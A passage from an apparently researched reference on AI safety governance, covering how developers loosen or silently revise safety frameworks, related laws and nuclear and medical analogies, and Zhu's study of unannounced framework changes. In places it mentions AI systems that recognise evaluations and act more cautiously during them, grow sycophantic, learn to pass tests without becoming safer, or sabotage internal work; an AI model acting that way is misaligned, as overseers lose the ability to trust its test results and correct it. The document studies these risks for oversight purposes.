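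These results don't fully settle whether Google followed its rule. The rule covered later versions of a model, so 3.1 Pro was not exempt for being based on 3 Pro. The rule also referred to performance in general, not just dangerous abilities, and a gain of this size is hard to call immaterial. According to Mowshowitz, Google's corrected position was that the framework did not require a new assessment but that it had done extra testing anyway. If that testing amounted to a full assessment before launch, Google did what the rule required even though it denied that the rule applied. Outsiders can't check this because Google has not published the dates of the tests.

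Before the link to Gemini 3.1 Pro was clear, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics had misidentified the problem. He said companies should test every model at a high spending level from the start, because anyone willing to pay for more computing could already get similar abilities out of the older model. Mowshowitz replied that Google's method needed its own tests if it was better than what outsiders could build, and that making such a method cheap and easy also helps malicious users. Brown's proposal would deal with a mode that only uses more computing, but it would not have removed the need to assess a new model.

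Gallagher describes two other disputes over what a company's rule covered. In August 2025 xAI adopted a limit on deploying models that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics thought OpenAI's framework required more safeguards against misaligned behaviour than the model had, but OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. No independent body had authority to settle any of these disputes before the model's release.

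### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting training into small steps. But the total determines only whether the law covers a model, not when the developer must review it again.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "substantially modified", but these larger companies must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. The law appears to allow a company either to count all changes since its last report or to compare each update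 only with the one before.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Because this requirement does not depend on any single change, the summaries can reflect the combined effect of many changes.

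A large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision*, a study of how fully developers announce such revisions.

The duty also applies only to the document a company uses as its legal framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law. OpenAI made a similar split, with its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the legal document in California. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to justify dropping its core commitment to pause development from the voluntary policy in February 2026, though it published its reasons anyway. Its policy is also stricter than the law on timing, since it requires the company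 to publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code. Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the company considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation.

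A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, changes in how people use the model, and more computing power used for answers. Deep Think would probably have needed an update even if it had run on the old model. A weakened safeguard could also require an update, since the explanation normally depends on safeguards. If a deliberate change requires an update, the company must finish its risk assessment before releasing the change, and then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

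For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, or in a few other cases, such as when it is about to release a more capable model. A series of small changes therefore leads to a report even if no single change would have required one. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

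New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. Its main addition is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the information | Do small changes add up? |
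|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, models | New or "substantially modified" model | By deployment | The public | Only if the developer's own criteria count them |
| California, internal use | Passage of time | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, if the developer's assessment covers them |
| California, frameworks | "Material modification" | 30 days | The public | No rule for adding them |
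| EU Code, models | Reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or six months pass | Before a deliberate change goes live; otherwise a reasonable time | AI Office | Yes, in the six-month update |
| EU Code, frameworks | Any update | Five business days | AI Office | Yes, in a yearly assessment of the framework |
| New York, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | The public and the new state office | Largely as in California |

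Gallagher sees a weakness in laws that let companies both write their own rules and check their own compliance. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law's lack of detailed standards is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good ones. His argument supports leaving the tests to technical experts, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave "substantially modified" undefined, because legislators can require companies to count changes since their last published assessment without knowing how to test a model.

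### How nuclear plants decide which changes need approval

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because plant operators make far too many changes for a regulator to approve each one. Under a US rule, 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may make a change without the regulator's approval after checking it against the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it is designed to withstand.

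Until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised the rule in 1999, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". This meant a change that might make a known type of accident or equipment failure more likely or more harmful, might create a new type, or reduced a defined margin of safety. Unlike most AI triggers, this test directly covered changes that weakened protection.

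For years, refuelling at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut departed from what its safety report assumed. The report for Unit 1 assumed that workers would normally move about a third of the reactor's fuel into a storage pool, but they routinely moved all of it, sometimes much sooner after shutdown than the report allowed. This could put more heat into the pool than the operator had analysed. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, raised the problem in 1992 and eventually took it to the NRC. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's staff had known about the practice and had not treated it as a violation.

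By the spring of 1996 all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down, and reviewers had found many other places where the plant no longer matched its documents. In 1997 the NRC fined the operator $2.1 million, then a record, and Unit 1 never restarted.

Millstone is a case of what Snook calls practical drift. The operator could not properly apply the test to a practice that its staff no longer saw as a departure from the safety report. The same could happen to an AI developer if, for instance, analysts stopped reviewing a type of alert that the system card still described as reviewed. A rule about proposed changes would not catch this. Someone would have to compare the system card with what staff actually do. The NRC asked for a similar comparison after Millstone, when it told every operator to show that its plant matched its design documents.

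The NRC also found the old test too strict because, read literally, it required approval for even a trivial increase in risk. Since the revision, an operator needs approval only if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or would meet certain other criteria, such as making a new type of accident possible.

This created a risk that many minimal increases would add up, especially since each change an operator makes becomes part of the description against which it checks the next. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed limits the problem for radiation doses. A change counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Each increase narrows the gap, so the maximum for the next one is smaller. After ten changes of the maximum size, 35% of the original gap would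 remain (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), whereas ten changes that each used a tenth of the original gap would leave none.

AI developers can't yet copy this formula because they have neither a measured safety level nor an agreed limit. The record-keeping would be easier to copy. Operators must keep a written evaluation of each change they assess under the rule, including those that need no approval, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. SB 53 does not require a log of changes that a developer judged too small to report. The EU Code comes closer, because signatories must keep their documentation of evaluations and safeguards up to date and provide it to the AI Office on request.

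### Medical devices with pre-approved changes

The FDA lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. When Feng and colleagues studied update policies in 2019, the agency was only considering this. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022, and the FDA published detailed guidance for AI software two years later.

A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will test each one and what result it must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company that makes software for reading X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than a stated limit. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.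 Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules.

The FDA's guidance directly addresses the accumulation of changes. Manufacturers should compare each planned change with the device as it was before any of them, and describe how the changes affect each other and what they do together. In separate guidance on ordinary software changes, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare the current device with the last version it cleared, so a series of minor edits can eventually require a new application.

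An AI developer could write a similar plan for a classifier. The plan might let staff adjust the blocking threshold as long as the classifier still stops a set share of attacks, including newly generated ones, and require a full review otherwise. Planning would be harder for a general chatbot than for a medical device. An X-ray program has one intended use, and its manufacturer can list most of the ways it might fail. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and some are actively looking for failures its developer did not anticipate. In the US, AI developers also have no equivalent of FDA clearance, so no outside body has approved a baseline for judging later changes.

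### Models that learn while people use them

Most of these rules depend on having an update to review. A developer normally trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model. The memory features in current chatbots, by contrast, store notes about a user but don't change the weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from each suggestion its users accept or reject. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals with a good reason for asking. If the assistant learns from what satisfies people, it gradually refuses less often. It might also pick up knowledge of hacking from legitimate conversations, or learn to recognise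 tests and behave more cautiously during them. After six months, the pre-release evaluation would no longer describe the system accurately, even though nobody had decided to change it.

The mechanism behind the falling refusals is similar to the one OpenAI described in GPT-4o, where a reward based on user ratings helped make the model sycophantic. OpenAI was able to reverse that by restoring the previous version. A developer could also save regular copies of a continually learning model, but it would have to work out which copy came before the problem, and restoring that copy would discard everything useful the model had learned since.

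The article proposes that developers log what a model learns, keep the model within a measurable distance of the version they tested, and automatically re-evaluate it if it goes further. The tested version would again serve as a frozen baseline, but nobody has settled how to measure the distance from it. A small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so the developer would probably have to measure behaviour itself. If the developer tests frequently, the model might learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Another proposal would separate the parts of a model that hold its safety training from the parts that learn, but safety training currently affects the same weights as everything else.

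In January 2026 the article's author thought that continual learning at scale was still far off for the most advanced models. If it arrives, rules tied to events will be hard to apply. Google checks for material gains after a round of post-training, but a model that never stops learning would have no such endpoint. California's law refers to a "substantially modified version", which would be difficult to identify in a system that changes slightly every day. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and the EU's six-month updates would still be due because they depend on the calendar.

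## How can erosion be told apart from a justified change to a safeguard?

A reporting rule can reveal that a developer loosened a safeguard, but not whether it had a good reason. The safeguard may have been too strict to begin with, or it may have been about right and become inconvenient. The two cases can look alike from outside, because in both the company may announce that it has learned something and that the new safeguard is better.

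### Good reasons to loosen a safeguard

Safeguards often get in the way of legitimate work. A classifier that can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a would-be attacker blocks both, and the researcher may switch to a model with weaker protection. Refusals can also harm people directly. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide avoids giving bad advice, but it may leave a person in crisis without help.

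Early safety rules also involved a lot of guesswork. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic reduced this trigger to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, explaining that it had chosen the original rule partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. The 2024 revision also removed a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, because the science of testing could not support such a precise number.

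Sometimes a more precise safeguard makes a blunt one unnecessary. The same revision let Anthropic protect models for internal use and trusted customers through access controls and monitoring, but models on general release still had to withstand intensive attacks by testers.

A company that just wants fewer obstacles can give all these reasons too. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, a shortfall it judged to pose minimal risk. The new version of the policy then dropped the requirement. Anthropic may have discovered that the rule demanded something impossible, or changed the rule to match what its staff were already doing, or both.

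### What outsiders can tell from a revised framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through further attack testing and revised threat models. In the next version, it said it may do so if monitoring shows a need. Google DeepMind had also used a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example in one of its thresholds,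 but the new wording referred only to a substantial acceleration.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They concluded that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening. A company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public text, or do the opposite.

Outsiders also lack a fixed standard. Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept in terms that others can verify. Without such a limit, neither a company nor its critics can show whether a loosened safeguard still keeps risk low enough.

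Change logs would solve only part of the problem. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite as a change that came with extensive public reasoning. But a company can explain a bad decision at length, so readers need some way to judge the explanation.

### Six questions to ask about a loosened safeguard

The following test is this reference's own synthesis of the accident research, the statistics of repeated testing and recent disputes about AI companies' rules, and nobody has validated it.

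1. Did the company state evidence? The evidence has to concern risk, or how well the safeguard works. Complaints about refusals show that a safeguard is costly, but not that it is unnecessary.
2. Did the evidence exist before the decision? A company that decides first can usually find something supportive afterwards.
3. Did the company fix its criterion in advance? Medical researchers set a non-inferiority margin before a trial, because afterwards anyone can choose a margin that the result happens to meet.
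4. Did the change coincide with a launch that it made possible? A company that can't release a product under the old rule has a strong motive to find fault with the rule.
5. Would the same kind of evidence have led the company to tighten the safeguard? If a year without incidents is a reason to delete a monitoring rule, an incident should be a reason to add one.
6. Can outsiders check the change, and can the company reverse it? Both are much easier if the company has kept a working copy of the old version.

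The first question matters most, because loosening a safeguard because of cost or competition is erosion unless evidence shows that the old level of protection was unnecessary. The other questions help show whether the evidence led to the decision or was added afterward. Timing is the weakest sign, since a new model often makes a neglected rule relevant for the first time, and good-faith revisions therefore also cluster around launches.

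The test does not show whether a change was wise. A company can follow the evidence and still be wrong, and an erosive change can turn out to be harmless.

### The biology classifier in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 does well on most of these questions. The company had announced the direction of the change two months earlier, at the model's launch, and it later reported that blocked biology requests had fallen by about 85%.

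Anthropic also used the robustness of its 2025 classifiers as a minimum standard. It had recently responded to evidence in the other direction too, tightening Fable 5's safeguards after the report of a way to bypass them.

However, the 85% figure can't justify the change on its own, because a classifier can block fewer requests by raising fewer false alarms or by missing more real attacks. Suppose the old version blocked 1,000 requests, of which 990 were harmless and 10 were dangerous, and the new version blocks 150 of them. Those 150 may include all 10 dangerous requests. But if the new rules let harmless and dangerous requests through at the same rate, the 150 include only one or two dangerous ones.

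To rule out the second possibility, a developer needs to report how many dangerous requests each version of the safeguard stops under the same attacks. A sceptic could still object that the developer chose the attacks, and that real attackers will adapt to the new rules. Outside testers could address that objection by running their own attacks on both versions.

If the new classifier stops at least as many attacks as the old one, the change is clearly evidence-driven adaptation. The fall in blocked requests shows only that the safeguard disrupts users less, not that it still stops as many attacks.

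### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to pause the development or release of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that commitment. Anthropic explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results.

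Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Ambiguous results weakened the case for action, especially when US politics favoured competitiveness over safety. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the requirements planned for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

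Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had earlier dismissed a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were very clear. It also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Habryka still wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for making a promise it did not keep.

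Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary. They first reacted negatively, but came to prefer an honest retreat to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept. They note that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use. It also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

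Williams and Freund also point out that the promise always had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened over time. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk. In February 2026 it dropped the promise. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen a wider exception, then the removal of a promise that already had a wide exception. A comparison with the 2023 version would have shown that Anthropic had gone from a nearly unconditional promise to none.

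The change does poorly on the fifth question. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's biology threshold, so it added safeguards. In February 2026, it cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to drop the pause commitment.

The timing of the rewrite is suggestive but inconclusive. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and only recommended, for the whole industry, that companies make such a case. But Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risk from its newest model, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change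 for about a year.

That week, the Pentagon was also pressing Anthropic to relax its limits on military use and threatening to cancel a $200 million contract. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear connection between that dispute and the new policy.

Anthropic mainly argued that one company could not achieve the old level of protection alone. It did not argue that the protection was unnecessary, and it still recommends much of it for the industry. It also claimed that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. That is an argument about risk, but it rests on a forecast that is very hard to test. The change therefore fits the definition of an erosive change to a commitment, even though Anthropic explained it openly and may have been right to make it.

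### Two revisions before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of requirements for preventing the theft of a model's weights. The only insiders the earlier version had explicitly excluded from its scope were highly sophisticated ones under the control of a foreign state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

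In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that protection against these insiders was unnecessary at that stage. It said the biological risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. For models that could automate AI research, the company was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage work inside the company.

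Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". The new standard excluded any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", which Greenblatt thought could include a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by hacking an employee's account, so a standard that excludes insiders may also offer less protection against outsiders. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard but acknowledged that it might have.

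Another broken promise came to light at the launch. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to defining the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that commitment in March 2025 and explained in the changelog that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. The summary on its website did not mention the change.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on launch day that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without the promised definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Obsolete, the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to give early notice of danger, and the new policy did not include them.

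Anthropic's reasons for excluding insiders are coherent, but it published no data to support them, such as the number of employees affected. The timing looks bad, though it has an innocent explanation. A company about to apply a standard for the first time will read it closely and may find real faults in it. Anthropic was also cautious in putting Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it had established that the model needed those protections.

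A dated internal assessment of whether Anthropic met the old security standard on 13 May would settle much of this dispute. If Anthropic met the standard, the launch did not depend on the revision. Otherwise, the company could have released Opus 4 on schedule only by lowering the standard or using temporary measures.

### ChatGPT's rules for conversations about self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they added a claim that the company had weakened its self-harm safeguards (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025).

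In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that OpenAI twice changed ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm. ChatGPT originally had instructions to refuse to discuss the subject. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly instructed it to stay in such conversations and give users space to feel heard, while not encouraging self-harm. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and replaced the ban with an instruction to take extra care. The family claims that OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product.

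eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the specifics but said it continuously refines its systems to protect users better. The family's lawyers call the earlier refusals a critical protection. A reasonable argument for replacing them is that a supportive answer directing someone to a crisis line may help more than a refusal, but this depends on the model reliably giving such answers, including late in a long conversation.

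Outsiders can check part of the claim because OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, including versions for both dates in the complaint. TIME quoted guidelines from July 2022 that called for a refusal, and guidance from May 2024 telling the assistant not to "change or quit the conversation". A news story carried by techyes reported that under the February 2025 version, the model still should not encourage self-harm. This shows that OpenAI had not dropped all its restrictions, but it does not contradict the complaint, because the family does not claim that OpenAI allowed the model to encourage self-harm.

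The dates of these documents do not show when ChatGPT itself changed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) describes the May version as a first draft that the company had not yet used in that form, although parts came from earlier training guidance. OpenAI's staff may therefore have applied a similar rule before May, or the new wording may have affected the model only later.

The family also alleges that Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. One person's history cannot show whether the February revision caused that increase, because a worsening crisis could also have caused it.

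It is also unclear whether the May 2024 change made a launch possible, since OpenAI could presumably have released GPT-4o with the old refusal rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised in August 2025 to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations and for people in crisis, so it was willing to tighten them after evidence of harm. But no public information shows what evidence OpenAI had when it changed the rules, though the lawsuit may bring out internal documents that do.

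### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how OpenAI interpreted its Preparedness Framework, whose text had not changed. Critics said the model's high cybersecurity classification required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Gallagher reports that OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. But on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI considered the framework's wording "ambiguous" and read it as requiring safeguards against misalignment only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

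On Gallagher's account, this case does badly on the test. OpenAI defended itself with an argument about wording, which is not evidence that the model was safe without the disputed safeguards. The launch also depended on OpenAI's reading of the wording, because under the critics' reading the model was not ready for release. And OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about autonomy in favour of fewer safeguards, whereas Anthropic had treated uncertainty about a dangerous ability in Claude Opus 4 as a reason for more.

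If Adler and Mowshowitz are right about the wording, this change was erosive. It resembles Snook's practical drift, except that OpenAI disclosed the gap. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed the change, because the only public sign of it was in the safety report.

Companies can limit this problem by deciding in advance how to handle unclear rules. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what an ambiguous passage meant, and the company aimed to clarify it in the next version. The company still makes the decision, but its interpretation should eventually appear in the text.

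### Where the test gives no verdict

| Question | Biology classifier | Pause commitment | Insider exclusion | Self-harm rules (alleged) | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company state evidence? | Yes, about blocked requests | Partly, though much of it concerned politics and competition | Reasons, but no data | Unknown | No, it argued about wording |
| Did it exist before the decision? | Probably | Mostly | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable |
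| Was the criterion fixed in advance? | Yes, a minimum level of robustness | No | No | Unknown | Yes, but OpenAI disputed its meaning |
| Did the change make a launch possible? | No | Unclear | Possibly | Probably not | Yes, if the critics are right |
| Would similar evidence have led to tightening? | Yes, it had that summer | Yes in 2025, but not in 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI promised to tighten in August 2025 | Apparently not |
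| Can outsiders check it? | Only with access to both versions | The text, yes | The text, but not the security | The text, but not when the model changed | Only through OpenAI's own disclosure |

The test is inconclusive for the insider exclusion and the self-harm rules because the answers depend on what people inside the companies knew and when. For the classifier, it does not show whether protection stayed as strong. Its result is clearer for the pause commitment, largely because Anthropic published so much of its reasoning.

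This gives companies a perverse incentive to stay silent, because a company that explains a change gives critics something to use against it, when making the same change without comment might have earned only a row of "unknown" entries. A fair reader should therefore not treat "unknown" as a favourable answer, especially when the company could easily have provided the information.

If every loosening brings accusations of bad faith, companies may keep rules that don't work, or write rules so vague that they never have to loosen them. Anthropic's old three-month testing rule shows this is a real concern. The more harm a change could do if the company is wrong, the more evidence the company should need. A small change to a rule about profanity needs much less evidence than a change to a classifier for biological weapons.

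### The record a developer would have to keep

The test works only if the developer records its reasoning as it makes each decision. Suppose a team wants to relax a chemistry classifier. On 1 March, before testing, the team writes down that the new version must at least halve false alarms and still stop 95% of attacks, including newly generated ones. On 20 March, tests show that false alarms have fallen by 60% and that the classifier stops 96% of attacks. The team approves the change on 25 March.

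The record would contain these dates and results, a comparison with a frozen baseline, the name of the person who approved the change, and any launch that depended on it. It would also include a condition for reversing the decision, such as restoring the old classifier if the new one stops fewer than 94% of fresh attacks.

Records of single decisions would rarely show whether similar evidence would have led to tightening, which is the fifth question. A complete log could, if it included proposals the company rejected. Suppose a company faces ten borderline decisions in a year and loosens the safeguard every time. If it were equally likely to tighten or loosen each time, this would happen only about once in a thousand years (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). The pattern could still have an innocent explanation, such as the company deliberately starting with very strict safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable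 5, but the company would have to show that this was its plan from the beginning.

A company could also backdate a new or edited record. To prevent this, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each record on the day the record is made. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The hash would not reveal the record's contents, but an auditor who later received the record could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

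Even a perfect log of decisions would miss weakening that nobody decided on, such as code reviews that become less careful as the amount of code grows. To detect this weakening, a company also needs regular measurements like the ones Carlucci and colleagues propose.

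## How much of a change to a published safety framework can a reader detect?

Outsiders seldom see a developer's internal records, but anyone can read its safety framework. When a developer revises the framework, it usually publishes a changelog, blog post or other summary of the changes. Many readers depend on these accounts because comparing two long policy documents line by line takes hours. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how complete the accounts are.

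### How Zhu traced each commitment

Zhu collected 43 framework files and nine related documents from the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, some of them saved by the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages. Seven of the companies had revised their framework at least once, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full for the main analysis. Anthropic provided a complete marked-up comparison for five of the others, and Zhu treated those separately.

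Zhu compared the two versions commitment by commitment, counting any statement that binds the company to a practice, however firmly, from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that covers the same subject, even if the company had moved or reworded it. Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Commitments found only in the newer version counted as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

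A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material because it makes a commitment less binding, but renumbering a section is not.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

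| Zhu's code | What changed | What the company wrote about it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta had ruled out releasing high-risk models, and now allows it with sufficient safeguards | The measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises every twelve | It was "adjusting the update cadence" |
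| Silent | OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", and now has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Nothing in any of the changelog's twelve items |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has two forms, because a reader could count a vague mention either way:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

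lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31, and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 31% (27 of 86), or 67% (58 of 86) if the partly announced changes are included.

### What the companies left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account that Zhu could check.

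| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
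| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The company announced about a third of the changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed. For another third, it named only the general subject, and the reader had to find the change.

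The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them. They contained 88 material changes, including one in June 2026 that replaced the numerical limit on how often a model may lie with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu leaves these revisions out of the rates, so xAI has no score. Counting its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

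A partial announcement can reveal little about what changed. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, so readers knew to look at the thresholds, but not that the one for AI that speeds up AI research had become looser. The old wording included an example, "e.g. 2x" the rate in 2020–2024, that critics could check against a measure of progress. Without it, they have only the word "substantially". The old threshold also applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. Version 3.0 dropped "can or", which may matter more, because a model now reaches the threshold only after someone has used it this way.

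One of the silent changes was to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the required safety procedures. Under the October 2024 version, the company would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the required safeguards were ready, and could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog. Anthropic retained a separate promise to pause training stronger models until its security was good enough, then openly dropped it in February 2026. Someone who followed only the company's announcements would have missed the 2024 change.

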